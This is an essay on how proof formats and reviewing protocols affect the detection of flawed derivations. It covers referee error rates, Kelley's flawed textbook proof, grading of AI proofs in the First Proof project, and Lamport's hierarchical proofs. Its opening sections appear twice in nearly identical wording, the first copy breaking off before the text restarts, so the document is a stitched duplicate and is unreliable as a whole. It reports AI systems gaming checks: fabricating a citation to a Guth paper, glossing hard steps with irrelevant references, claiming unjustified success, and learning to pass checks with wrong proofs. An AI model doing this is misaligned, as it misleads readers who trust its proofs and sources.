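# Presentation formats and reviewing protocols that make flawed derivations easier to catch

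## How flawed derivations get past their readers

A derivation is a chain of steps meant to establish a conclusion, such as a physicist's calculation of a decay rate or an engineer's argument that a bridge will carry its load. A mathematical proof is the strictest kind, since every step must follow with certainty from earlier steps or known results. Mathematicians traditionally check proofs by refereeing, in which a journal sends the manuscript to one or more specialists, who read it and report back.

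Referees miss many errors. In *Errors in Proofs*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport went through 51 reviews that the mathematician George Bergman had written for *Mathematical Reviews*, which covers papers already in print. Lamport counted errors in exactly a third of the papers. That is one careful reader's sample, but Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, also found errors after having an AI model check a few dozen published papers. The model flagged mistakes in five, and all five turned out to be real. Such mistakes rarely get a public correction, though specialists know about them. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of proof and peer review, argues that correctness, which the public assumes referees guarantee, is what they are least able to guarantee for long proofs.

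AI has made the checking problem much larger. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once, produced by an internal model from about 4,000 attempted problems. About half were unverified at release, according to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), and within days OpenAI withdrew three over a sign error and revised fourteen. Human review of a single ordinary proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

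AI checking may already be improving what people post. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), by Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich, reports the results of a search for counterexamples to the claims of recent preprints. Of 656 papers from before August 2026, 5.95% had a central claim that needed reworking, compared with two of 137 papers (1.46%) from August and September. Many of Gehrunger's colleagues say they now run drafts through a model before posting, which could explain the drop, though its size is uncertain with only two such papers in the later group.

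### Terms

A derivation's author is the person or model that produces it, and its checker is the person or model that judges it. A lemma is an intermediate statement with its own proof, which the author uses to reach the main result. A format is a rule for how the author writes the derivation, such as "number every step and put a reason under it". A protocol is a rule for how the checker goes through it, such as "redo the longest calculation by hand before reading anything else".

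A flaw is a defect that leaves the conclusion unproved. It can take several forms:

- A false step: the author writes "p is prime, so p is odd", and p could be 2.
- An unjustified step: the author writes that a series "clearly" converges, when the convergence is the hard part of the problem.
- A missing case: the author divides both sides of an equation by x and never deals with x = 0.
- A misused citation: the author applies to an open interval a theorem that holds only for closed ones.
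- A changed statement: the problem asks about all even numbers, and the author proves the result for powers of two.

This is narrower than what Lamport counted, which was any incorrect statement that the author believed, because an incorrect remark in an aside can be harmless. It is also broader in one respect, because a proof can be flawed without containing a false sentence. The series in the example, for instance, may well converge.

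Computer proof checkers catch most of the problems on this list. Lean, the best known, accepts a proof written in its formal language only if every step follows. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42% of the results in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean certificate. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem, so human readers still have to catch a changed statement. Four days after the release, by the same account, nobody had confirmed the match. The other 58% came with no complete certificate, so their readers have to check ordinary prose.

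Gaming a format or protocol means satisfying it while leaving the flaw in place. It can happen without intent. If training rewards a model whenever its proofs pass a check, the model can learn to write proofs that pass, and some of those will be wrong.

### Measuring a check

Three numbers describe how well a check works. The detection rate is the share of flawed proofs, or of known errors, that the check catches. The false rejection rate is the share of valid proofs that it rejects. Precision is the share of reported errors that are real.

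Detection rate, false rejection rate and precision are each insufficient alone. A checker who rejects every proof has a detection rate of 100%, but also a false rejection rate of 100%. Precision, the share of reported errors that are real, depends heavily on how many of the proofs are flawed. Suppose a checker rejects 80% of flawed proofs and 10% of valid ones, reports one error per rejected proof, and always names the real error when the rejected proof is flawed. If 500 of 1,000 proofs are flawed, the checker rejects 400 flawed proofs and 50 valid ones, so precision is 400 out of 450, or 89%. If only 50 are flawed, the same checker rejects 40 flawed proofs and 95 valid ones, and precision falls to 40 out of 135, or 30%.

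A checker can reject a flawed proof because of a step that is correct, so a rejection does not show that the checker found the real error. Studies that record only the verdict count such a rejection as a success, even though the checker missed the error and raised a false alarm.

Papers also name these quantities differently, which makes results tables easy to misread. Some call the detection rate "recall". Others treat valid proofs as the positives, so the detection rate becomes the "true negative rate", "recall" is the share of valid proofs that the checker accepts, and "precision" is the share of accepted proofs that are valid. A recall of 95% may therefore mean that a checker catches 95% of flawed proofs, or that it accepts 95% of valid proofs and perhaps most of the flawed ones too.

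### A flawed proof in a standard textbook

John Kelley's *General Topology* (1955) contains a short proof of the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem that is wrong in a way most readers do not notice. Suppose f maps a set A into a set B and g maps B into A, and both are one-to-one, meaning that neither sends two points to the same place. Then, by the theorem, there is a one-to-one function from A onto B, meaning one that reaches every point of B. This is obvious for finite sets, since neither can be larger than the other, but infinite sets require an argument because f and g may each miss part of their target.

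Kelley's argument, which Ayala-Rincón and Silva, in *Why We Need Structured Proofs in Mathematics*, reprint in full, goes as follows. Assume that A and B have no points in common. Call x an ancestor of y if one can get from x to y by applying f and g in turn. Since both functions are one-to-one, each point has at most one immediate predecessor, so its ancestors form a single trail leading backwards. Now sort the points of A by how many ancestors they have: A_E holds those with an even number, A_O those with an odd number, A_I those with infinitely many. Sort B into B_E, B_O and B_I in the same way. Then, Kelley writes, observe that:

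- f maps A_E onto B_O,
- f maps A_I onto B_I,
- g⁻¹ (the function g run backwards) maps A_O onto B_E.

If all of that holds, the theorem follows, because the function that equals f on A_E and A_I and g⁻¹ on A_O is one-to-one from A onto B.

The argument works in the following example. Let A consist of points a₀, a₁, a₂, … and B of points b₀, b₁, b₂, …, and let both functions raise the subscript by one, so that f(a₀) = b₁, g(b₀) = a₁, and so on. Then a₀ has no ancestors, b₁ has one (a₀), a₂ has two (b₁ and a₀), and in general a point's subscript is its number of ancestors. The function f takes a₀, a₂, a₄ to b₁, b₃, b₅, so it maps even to odd, as Kelley says. The combined function swaps neighbours, taking a₀ to b₁, a₁ to b₀, a₂ to b₃, a₃ to b₂, and so on, so it reaches every point of B.

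The reason for the first claim seems plain. The ancestors of f(a) are a itself and the ancestors of a, so if a has an even number of ancestors, f(a) has an odd number.

But a might already be one of its own ancestors. In the smallest possible example, A = {a} and B = {b}, with f(a) = b and g(b) = a. The ancestors of a are b, because g(b) = a, and a itself, because f(a) = b. The ancestors of b are also a and b. Both points have two ancestors, so a lies in A_E and f(a) = b lies in B_E. By Kelley's first claim, b should lie in B_O, which is empty. The third claim fails on the same example, since A_O is empty and B_E is not. Ayala-Rincón and Silva trace both failures to cycles, meaning points that f and g eventually carry back to where they started.

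The theorem is true, and Kelley's final function is correct, but his reasons for its being correct are false. In the one-point example the function correctly sends a to b, and it works on every other cycle too. A cycle alternates between A and B, so it has an even number of points, and each of them has the whole cycle as its ancestors. All the cycle's points in A are therefore in A_E, where the final function uses f, and f maps them exactly onto the cycle's points in B.

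It still counts as a flaw, because the text offers no other reasons. A reader who strikes out the false claims has nothing left to show that the function is one-to-one and onto. The repair is short. Ayala-Rincón and Silva define the ancestors of a point as a sequence instead of a set, so that a trail running round a cycle goes a, b, a, b without end. Points on cycles then have infinitely many ancestors, they move to A_I and B_I, and the trouble disappears. (They also count each point as its own zeroth ancestor, which swaps "even" and "odd" in their version.)

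This makes the proof a hard test for any checking method. Neither searching for counterexamples to the theorem nor testing the final function on examples will reveal the error. A checker has to ask whether the intermediate claim, "one more ancestor", is always true. Nothing on the page prompts that question, because Kelley gives no reason for the claim, only the word "observe". Lamport (1993) reported in *How to Write a Proof* that the proof was wrong and that he found the error only when he wrote out the steps in detail.

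### Where the flaws lie in AI proofs

Kelley's slip was a human error in a half-page proof. The best public record of how AI proofs go wrong comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems. In June 2026, the project set the ten problems described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). Each came from a contributor's own research and had a human proof of at most eight pages that had never been made public. Four AI systems had one attempt at each problem, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses, meaning software that calls a model many times and has its work checked along the way. Teams at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, at UCLA and at Princeton built the harnesses. One harness produced nothing for one problem because of a technical fault, which left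 39 solutions.

Thirty specialists graded these solutions without knowing which system had written each one. Two or three referees read each solution, and their reports later became material for a benchmark of checkers. The editors used the reports to give each solution one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, or reject. An error called for minor rather than major revisions if the referee was so sure a specialist could fix it that nobody would need to check the fix. By that standard, Kelley's proof would probably get minor revisions.

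The editors judged 5 of the 39 solutions essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19. Seven of the ten problems got at least one passing solution, counting minor revisions as a pass.

I would not read 19 rejections as 19 proofs that might have fooled someone.

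## How flawed derivations get past their readers

A derivation is a chain of steps meant to establish a conclusion, such as a physicist's calculation of a decay rate or an engineer's argument that a bridge will carry its load. A mathematical proof is the strictest kind, since every step has to follow with certainty from earlier steps or known results. Mathematicians traditionally check proofs by refereeing, in which a journal sends the manuscript to one or more specialists, who read it and report back.

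Referees miss many errors. In *Errors in Proofs*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport reports going through 51 reviews that the mathematician George Bergman had written for *Mathematical Reviews*, which covers papers already in print. By Lamport's count, exactly a third of the papers contained an error. The sample comes from one careful reader, but other evidence supports it. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, had an AI model check a few dozen published papers. The model flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. Such mistakes rarely get a public correction; specialists just know about them. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of proof and peer review, argues that correctness is what referees are least able to guarantee for long proofs, even though the public assumes they guarantee it.

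AI has made the checking problem much larger. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once, which an internal model had produced from about 4,000 attempted problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that about half were unverified at release. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three over a sign error and revised fourteen. Human review of a single ordinary proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

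AI checking may already be improving what people post. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich charts the results of a search for counterexamples to claims in recent preprints. A central claim needed reworking in 5.95% of 656 papers from before August 2026, compared with 1.46% of 137 papers from August and September. Many of Gehrunger's colleagues say they now run drafts through a model before posting, which could explain the drop, but the later percentage represents only two papers.

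### Terms

The author produces a derivation, and the checker judges it. Either may be a person or a model. A lemma is an intermediate statement with its own proof, which the author uses to reach the main result. A format is a rule for how the author writes the derivation, such as "number every step and put a reason under it". A protocol is a rule for how the checker goes through the derivation, such as "redo the longest calculation by hand before reading anything else".

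A flaw is a defect that leaves the conclusion unproved. It can take several forms:

- A false step: the author writes "p is prime, so p is odd", and p could be 2.
- An unjustified step: the author writes that a series "clearly" converges, when the convergence is the hard part of the problem.
- A missing case: the author divides both sides of an equation by x and never deals with x = 0.
- A misused citation: the author applies to an open interval a theorem that holds only for closed ones.
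- A changed statement: the problem asks about all even numbers, and the author proves the result for powers of two.

Lamport counted any incorrect statement that the author believed, which is slightly different from counting flaws. An incorrect remark in an aside is not a flaw if it is harmless. A proof can also be flawed without containing a false sentence. The series in the example, for instance, may well converge.

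Computer proof checkers deal with most of this list. Lean, a widely used one, accepts a proof written in its formal language only if every step follows. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42% of the results in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean certificate. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem, so human readers still have to catch a changed statement. According to the same paper, nobody had yet confirmed the match four days after the release. The other 58% of the results had no complete certificate, so their readers had to check ordinary prose.

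Gaming a format or protocol means satisfying it while leaving the flaw in place. An author can do this without intending to. For example, if training rewards a model whenever its proofs pass a check, the model can learn to write proofs that pass, and some of those will be wrong.

### Measuring a check

A check's detection rate is the share of flawed proofs, or of known errors, that it catches. Its false rejection rate is the share of valid proofs that it rejects. Its precision is the share of reported errors that are real.

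No single one of these measures is enough. A checker who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%, but also a false rejection rate of 100%. Precision also depends heavily on what share of the proofs are flawed. Suppose a checker has a detection rate of 80% and a false rejection rate of 10%, reports one error per rejected proof, and always names the real error when the proof is flawed. If half of 1,000 proofs are flawed, the checker rejects 400 flawed proofs and 50 valid ones, so precision is 400 out of 450, or 89%. If only 50 of the 1,000 are flawed, the same checker rejects 40 flawed proofs and 95 valid ones, and precision falls to 30%.

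A checker can reject a flawed proof without finding the real error, by objecting to a step that is valid. Studies that record only the verdict count this as a success, even though the checker missed the error and raised a false alarm.

Papers also name these quantities differently, which makes their results easy to misread. Some call the detection rate "recall". Others treat valid proofs as the positives, which makes the detection rate the "true negative rate". In those papers, "recall" is the share of valid proofs that the checker accepts, and "precision" is the share of accepted proofs that are valid. A recall of 95% may therefore mean that a checker catches nearly every flawed proof, or that it accepts nearly every valid proof and perhaps most of the flawed ones.

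### A flawed proof in a standard textbook

John Kelley's *General Topology* (1955) contains a half-page proof of the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem with an error that is very easy to miss. The theorem is that if there are one-to-one functions f from a set A into a set B and g from B into A, then there is a one-to-one function from A onto B. One-to-one means that the function never sends two points to the same place, and onto means that it reaches every point of B. The theorem is obvious for finite sets, since neither set can be larger than the other, but infinite sets require an argument because f and g may each miss part of their target.

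Kelley's argument, which Ayala-Rincón and Silva, in *Why We Need Structured Proofs in Mathematics*, reprint in full, goes as follows. Assume that A and B have no points in common. Call x an ancestor of y if one can get from x to y by applying f and g in turn. Since both functions are one-to-one, each point has at most one immediate predecessor, so its ancestors form a single trail leading backwards. Now sort the points of A by how many ancestors they have: A_E holds those with an even number, A_O those with an odd number, A_I those with infinitely many. Sort B into B_E, B_O and B_I in the same way. Then, Kelley writes, observe that:

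- f maps A_E onto B_O,
- f maps A_I onto B_I,
- g⁻¹ (the function g run backwards) maps A_O onto B_E.

If all of that holds, the theorem follows, because the function that equals f on A_E and A_I and g⁻¹ on A_O is a one-to-one function from A onto B.

The argument works in the following case. Let A consist of points a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, let B consist of b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on, and let f(aₙ) = bₙ₊₁ and g(bₙ) = aₙ₊₁. Then a₀ has no ancestors, b₁ has one (a₀), a₂ has two (b₁ and a₀), and in general the subscript is the number of ancestors. The function f takes a₀, a₂, a₄ to b₁, b₃, b₅, so it takes even to odd, as Kelley says. The combined function swaps neighbouring subscripts, taking a₀ to b₁, a₁ to b₀, a₂ to b₃ and a₃ to b₂, so it reaches every point of B.

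The reason behind "f maps A_E onto B_O" seems plain enough. The ancestors of f(a) are a and the ancestors of a, so f(a) has one more ancestor than a, and an even number plus one is odd.

But a might already be on the list of its own ancestors. Suppose A and B are the smallest sets possible, A = {a} and B = {b}, with f(a) = b and g(b) = a. The ancestors of a are b, because g(b) = a, and a itself, because f(a) = b. The ancestors of b are also a and b. Both points have an even number of ancestors, so a lies in A_E and f(a) = b lies in B_E. Kelley's claim puts f(a) in B_O, which is empty. The claim about g⁻¹ fails on the same example, since A_O is empty and B_E is not. Ayala-Rincón and Silva trace both failures to cycles, meaning points that f and g eventually carry back to where they started.

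The theorem is true and Kelley's final function is correct, but Kelley's reasons for its being correct are false. In the one-point example the function sends a to b, as it should, and it is also right on every other cycle. A cycle alternates between A and B, so it has an even number of points, and each of them has the whole cycle as its ancestors. All the cycle's points in A therefore land in A_E, where the final function uses f, and f maps them onto the cycle's points in B.

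It still counts as a flaw, because Kelley offers no other reasons. A reader who strikes out the false claims has nothing left to show that the function is one-to-one and onto. The repair is short. Ayala-Rincón and Silva define the ancestors of a point as a sequence instead of a set, so that a trail running round a cycle goes a, b, a, b without end. Points on cycles then have infinitely many ancestors, they move to A_I and B_I, and the trouble disappears. (They also count each point as its own zeroth ancestor, which swaps "even" and "odd" in their version.)

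The proof is therefore a hard test for any checking method. A search for counterexamples to the theorem will find none, and testing the final function on examples will not reveal the error. A checker has to ask whether the intermediate claim of "one more ancestor" is always true, and Kelley's text does little to prompt that question, since its only support for the claim is the word "observe". Lamport (1993) reported in *How to Write a Proof* that the proof was wrong, and he found the error only by writing out the steps in detail.

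### Where the flaws lie in AI proofs

Kelley's slip was made by a human, but First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems, provides a detailed public record of AI proofs. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, June 2026) tested four systems on ten problems. Each problem had come up in a contributor's own research and had an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared in public. The systems had one attempt per problem, a 24-hour limit and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three, built by teams at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, at UCLA and at Princeton, were harnesses, meaning software that calls a model many times and has its work checked along the way. The ETH harness produced nothing for one problem because of a technical fault, which left 39 solutions.

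Thirty specialists graded these solutions without knowing which system had written which. Two or three referees reported on each solution, and their reports later became material for a benchmark of checkers. The editors used the reports to give each solution one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, or reject. An error called for minor rather than major revisions if the referee was so sure a specialist could fix it that nobody would need to check the fix. By that standard, Kelley's proof would probably get minor revisions.

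The editors judged 5 of the 39 solutions essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution, counting minor revisions as a pass. The number of rejections overstates how many of these proofs might have misled a reader. Nine of the rejected solutions came from the Princeton harness, whose team reported that technical faults had corrupted its runs. In five of the rejected solutions, including three of Princeton's, the system wrote somewhere in the text that the result was only partial.

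The referees repeatedly complained that the systems tended to work out the routine parts of an argument meticulously but gloss over the hardest steps, either by appealing to "standard arguments" or by citing papers that do not contain the result.

Problem 3 asked for which p a weighted sum of coin flips, each landing heads with probability p, reaches its average with probability at least p. UCLA's harness and ChatGPT each reduced the main range of p to two lemmas and attributed them to sources that contain neither. Referees found an explicit counterexample to one of UCLA's lemmas and noted that a slight variant of one of ChatGPT's would settle a form of a conjecture that is still open. ChatGPT's reduction was straightforward and appeared correct, but it left all of the difficulty in two lemmas that nobody had proved.

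Other flaws took up less of the text. On Problem 5, about random processes, ChatGPT gave a complete proof that cited a known result as holding everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere (outside a set of measure zero). The whole proof depended on the result holding everywhere, and the editors thought a non-specialist would have trouble isolating the mistake. On Problem 8, ChatGPT explained the easy material clearly and at length, then covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph that cited important but irrelevant works. The Princeton harness split Problem 6 into cases, solved an easy one and ended with an unjustified claim of success. UCLA's solution to Problem 4 proved a weaker theorem than the one required.

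Johannes Schmitt of the ETH team looked into the problems that no system solved, and told Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, that in some cases the systems lacked one critical and unexpected idea. A system missing such an idea can still write out the rest of the proof, which may partly explain why readers miss the flaw. If so, the amount of detail in a proof is a poor guide to its soundness. Detail may even mislead, because pages of correct routine work lead readers to trust the one paragraph that is wrong.

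Readers who check only the vague paragraphs can still miss errors. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes AI proofs with the crucial mistake hidden deep inside a tedious calculation. Correct solutions could also be hard to follow. One referee called the UCLA solution to Problem 6 essentially flawless technically but quite difficult to check line by line.

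We can't tell from these grades how often the referees themselves missed errors. They were specialists who met for two days and could ask each other mathematical questions for clarification, but nobody planted known errors to measure their detection rate.

The June results are also out of date. First Proof (2026) reported on October 14 that, in the third batch, the ETH team's harness solved nine of ten new problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Wrong answers now lose marks, to encourage systems to submit nothing instead. Writing and citation still lagged: referees found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions. Better authors still need checking, and in one respect the checker's job gets harder, because a larger share of the alarms are false. If nine proofs in ten are right, the checker from the earlier example, with 80% detection and 10% false rejection, raises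 slightly more false alarms than real ones.

Each remedy can be judged by what it makes an author disclose and by how much work it takes to satisfy with the flaw still there. In the second batch, for example, OpenAI's prompt for ChatGPT demanded "either complete proofs or careful citations for all intermediate statements". On Problem 4, ChatGPT supplied a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially equivalent to the problem itself. It attributed the theorem to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, but that paper contains no such statement. One invented reference was enough to meet the demand in form. Still, because ChatGPT had to name a specific source, anyone who opened Guth's paper at Proposition 9.1 could see that the theorem was not there.

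If a rule had required a reason for every step, Kelley, too, would probably have written "f(a) has exactly one more ancestor than a". That sentence is false and takes no more effort to write than the step it supports. A checker can also test it on a set with one point.

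## Hierarchical proofs

Kelley supported his false claim with the word "observe", and readers accepted it. To remedy this, Lamport proposes a format that puts a reason directly under every statement. That reason can itself be a numbered proof, with a reason under each of its statements, down to whatever level of detail the author chooses.

The idea came from computer science. Lamport was writing proofs about concurrent algorithms, in which several processes run at once. Such proofs are seldom deep, but they have many details to check. When he wrote them as lemmas in ordinary prose, he kept losing track of what he had already proved. Programmers handle complexity by dividing a program into parts and those parts into smaller parts, so he divided his proofs the same way. Lamport recalls that he first presented the format to an audience of mathematicians, many of whom attacked him for trying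 to take the fun out of mathematics.

### The rules

The fullest description of the format is by Lamport (2011), in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*. Its main rules are:

- Number every step. A step is one statement, and its proof is either a short paragraph or another sequence of numbered steps. Step 2.3, for example, is the third step in the proof of step 2.
- Name every fact that a step uses. "By 2.1, 2.2 and the Mean Value Theorem" is an acceptable reason, and "clearly" is not. Assumptions get names too, so that the author can cite exactly the one in use.
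- Give each assumption a scope, meaning the stretch of the proof in which it holds. The author writes the assumption after the word ASSUME and the goal after PROVE, and may use the assumption only in the proof of that step. If step 2 assumes that n is even, and step 2.1 deduces that n² is a multiple of 4, then the proof of step 3 can't cite step 2.1, because n may be odd there.
- Justify any change of goal. An author who wants to prove something other than the stated goal writes a SUFFICES step, and explains why the new goal implies the old one.
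- End every proof, at every level, with a Q.E.D. step, which stands for the statement that the proof set out to establish. After a list of cases, the reason under Q.E.D. also has to show that the cases cover everything.
- Keep detail underneath the step it belongs to. Readers can go through the top-level steps alone and open a sub-proof only where they have doubts. On a screen, software can hide the lower levels until somebody clicks on them.

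Mathematicians break long proofs into lemmas, but Lamport (2022) argues in *Making Math More Rigorous* that lemmas provide only one level of hierarchy, which is not enough for a complicated proof. Prose also leaves readers to work out where an assumption stops applying.

### Spivak's corollary

Lamport's worked example is a four-sentence proof from Michael Spivak's *Calculus*, a textbook with a reputation for rigour. The corollary being proved is that if a function f has positive slope f′(x) everywhere in an interval, then f is increasing there, meaning that f(a) < f(b) whenever a < b.

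Spivak takes two points a < b in the interval. At some point between them, the slope of f equals its average slope from a to b, (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a). The slope is positive at that point, so the fraction is positive. Since b − a is also positive, f(b) − f(a) must be positive.

Lamport begins by numbering these sentences as they stand and asking for a proof of each. The opening step has none. Read literally, it claims that the interval contains two different points, and Spivak's definition allows intervals with one point or no points at all. The ending breaks the Q.E.D. rule, because the proof stops at f(b) > f(a) and never returns to the claim that f is increasing. Both problems arise because Spivak didn't explain why he was choosing a and b in the first place. A SUFFICES step supplies the explanation. With the interval now called I, the proof becomes, in slightly condensed form:

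1. To prove the corollary, it suffices to assume (1.1) that a and b lie in I and (1.2) that a < b, and to derive f(b) > f(a). Reason: the definition of "increasing".
2. At some x between a and b, f′(x) = (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a). Reason: 1.1, 1.2, the differentiability of f on I, and the Mean Value Theorem.
3. f′ is positive everywhere between a and b. Reason: the corollary's hypothesis and 1.1.
4. The fraction in step 2 is positive. Reason: 2 and 3.
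5. Q.E.D. Reason: b − a is positive by 1.2, so step 4 gives f(b) > f(a), and by step 1 that is enough.

The rule about naming facts exposes another omission. Spivak's proof relies on the Mean Value Theorem without mentioning it. Once the author has named the theorem, a checker can look up what it requires, which is that f be differentiable between a and b and continuous from a to b inclusive. The corollary gives differentiability but says nothing of continuity. Continuity does follow, by a theorem 36 pages earlier in Spivak's book, so Lamport gives step 2 a proof of its own:

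- 2.1. f is differentiable from a to b inclusive. Reason: 1.1 and the hypothesis.
- 2.2. f is continuous from a to b inclusive. Reason: 2.1 and the earlier theorem.
- 2.3. Q.E.D. Reason: 2.1, 2.2 and the Mean Value Theorem.

Even here, step 2.3 doesn't cite assumption 1.2 (a < b), which the Mean Value Theorem also needs. Lamport's one-paragraph version of the same argument did cite it. The slip is harmless, but it illustrates that authors can only name the facts they notice they are using. Lamport invented the format, and he left one out in a three-line example about naming every fact.

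None of the omissions in Spivak's proof makes the derivation flawed. The corollary is true, a mathematician can easily fill in every gap, and Lamport agrees that the prose contains a correct proof. A checker who reported each omission as an error would have a precision of zero. The hierarchical format exposes gaps, but someone still has to judge which ones are serious.

### Why it should catch errors

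The argument that hierarchical proofs make flaws easier to catch depends on three premises: errors go unnoticed in inferences the author never wrote down, the format makes the author write those inferences down, and somebody then checks them.

There is good testimony that unwritten inferences can conceal errors. In the 1993 paper, Lamport describes returning to conventional proofs that Martín Abadi had written for a joint paper and that had convinced them both. When they restructured the proofs, they found serious mistakes in almost every one, though the theorems were correct. On their next project, they repeatedly sketched a proof on the blackboard that would have made a convincing conventional proof, then discovered that the conjecture was false when they tried to write the proof in the structured format. Lamport concluded that most errors come from stopping at too few levels.

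This is one author's experience, mostly with proofs about algorithms, where a forgotten condition can easily matter. He gives no count of proofs or errors and never compared the structured proofs with equally detailed prose. Some flaws are also plainly visible, such as ChatGPT's wrong attribution of a theorem to Larry Guth's paper. The Q.E.D. rule also misses a changed statement if the author changed it at the very top, because the last step then matches the wrong goal.

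It is less clear that the format makes authors write down the hidden inference. Each step needs a reason, but the author decides when a reason is good enough. Kelley could have given "one more ancestor" as the reason for his claim about A_E and stopped there. The problem becomes explicit only one level further down, where the author has to show that a point a isn't one of its own ancestors. Ayala-Rincón and Silva include that level in their repaired version, writing out the full sequence of ancestors for a and for f(a) so that a reader can count both.

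Lamport's rule of thumb is to expand a proof until the lowest statements are obvious, and then to continue for one more level. That would probably be enough to expose the error in Kelley's proof, but it takes discipline. One mathematician who corresponded with Lamport tried to find the error by writing a structured proof, and failed. When Lamport asked to see the attempt, the mathematician found the error while typing up his handwritten version, after what he described as hours of work. Lamport thinks it helped to be writing for another reader, though a second pass might have been enough by itself. In his 2022 paper, Lamport writes that authors have to be honest with themselves about what is obvious, and that if they don't care whether their proofs are correct, only a machine-checked proof will stop them from making errors.

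The premise that somebody then checks the written steps is the weakest of the three, at least if that person is a reader. Lamport found Kelley's error twice. He first found it around 1973, before he had invented the format, when he was preparing the theorem for an introductory class and had filled five pages explaining Kelley's half page. About twenty years later, he wanted a convincing wrong proof for a lecture and went back to Kelley's. He read it over and over, found nothing wrong, and began to doubt his memory. Then he started rewriting it as a structured proof and found the error within minutes.

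Lamport found the error twice and his correspondent found it once, each time while writing the proof out, not while reading a structured proof that somebody else had supplied. The Kelley story is therefore evidence for having the checker restructure the proof, but much weaker evidence for asking the author to do so. It may not be evidence for hierarchy, since the first discovery came from adding explanation without hierarchy. On the later occasions, the searchers also had been told, or half remembered, that there was an error, which a referee normally doesn't know.

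Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 AI models on formal logic. The models often used a bad inference in a proof but rejected the same inference when they saw it by itself. This is some evidence that writing a step down doesn't mean the author has checked it. But a written step can be checked separately, and that sometimes catches the error.

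*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) is a closer test of the rule about naming facts. Models judged each step in solutions to school and competition problems. They either saw everything up to that step or judged its logic using only its premises, meaning the smallest set of earlier steps needed to verify it. Restricting the models to the premises raised their accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

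Much of that gain came from labelling steps that were valid in themselves but relied on an earlier mistake, which has little to do with finding flaws. Software can find those steps by following the links from a bad step, and they don't affect whether the solution as a whole is flawed. On wrong solutions to grade-school problems, GPT-4o correctly labelled 13% of them when it saw the full text and 45% when it worked from premises. On steps that contained an error of their own, it improved only from 48% to 55%, though Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, improved from 61% to 75%.

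False alarms also increased. On competition problems that the solver had answered correctly, Llama's accuracy in judging steps fell from 96% to 78%, and GPT-4o's from 99% to 92%. These are 2024 models, so the accuracy levels are out of date, but the trade-off may still exist in newer models.

One result from this experiment suggests that checkers don't have to do the restructuring themselves. The models did about as well with premises picked out by a stronger model as with premises they had found themselves. But the stronger model was a neutral annotator, whereas an author who has overlooked a premise will leave it off the list.

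### Levels written for understanding

The mathematics educator Uri Leron proposed writing proofs in levels in 1983, before Lamport did. His format, also called "structured proofs", was meant to help students understand a proof. Lamport wants authors to justify each step, whereas Leron wants them to give the plan first and the details later, with comments on why the proof goes the way it does. Researchers sometimes treat the two as one idea despite this difference.

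Leron's own example is a proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Level 1 gives the plan, which is to suppose that only finitely many such primes exist and construct a number M that none of them divides but that must have a prime factor of this kind. An "elevator", a passage between levels, then explains where M comes from. Four times the product of these primes, plus 1, is not divisible by any of them, but it needn't have a prime factor of the right kind. Adding 3 instead of 1 guarantees such a factor, but makes the result divisible by 3, so Leron leaves 3 out of the product. Level 2 checks that this M works, and Level 3 proves a lemma used in Level 2.

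Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehending Structured Proofs*, tested whether Leron's format helps. They recruited 300 mathematics students from highly ranked US departments. Each student read either the primes proof or a calculus proof that a certain equation has no solution except zero, in a linear or a structured version, and then answered questions without looking back. The percentages of correct answers were:

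| Question | Calculus proof, linear | Calculus proof, structured | Primes proof, linear | Primes proof, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better summary | 63 | 76 | 67 | 74 |
| Transfer the idea to a new problem | 61 | 53 | 45 | 38 |
| Say how a claim is justified or used | 85 | 84 | 54 | 40 |
| Apply the proof to a diagram or example | 69 | 78 | 91 | 63 |

Only two of these differences were statistically significant. Readers of the structured calculus proof were better at picking a summary, but readers of the structured primes proof were much worse at applying that proof to an example.

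Both proofs were correct, so the study measured comprehension rather than error detection. The question about how the primes proof uses the lemma was the closest to a checker's work, since a checker has to trace facts from their proofs to their uses. Students who read the structured version scored 40% on it, against 54% for the other students, a gap that could be due to chance. The students were also new to the format, and some reviewers thought the structure of this particular proof was needlessly complicated.

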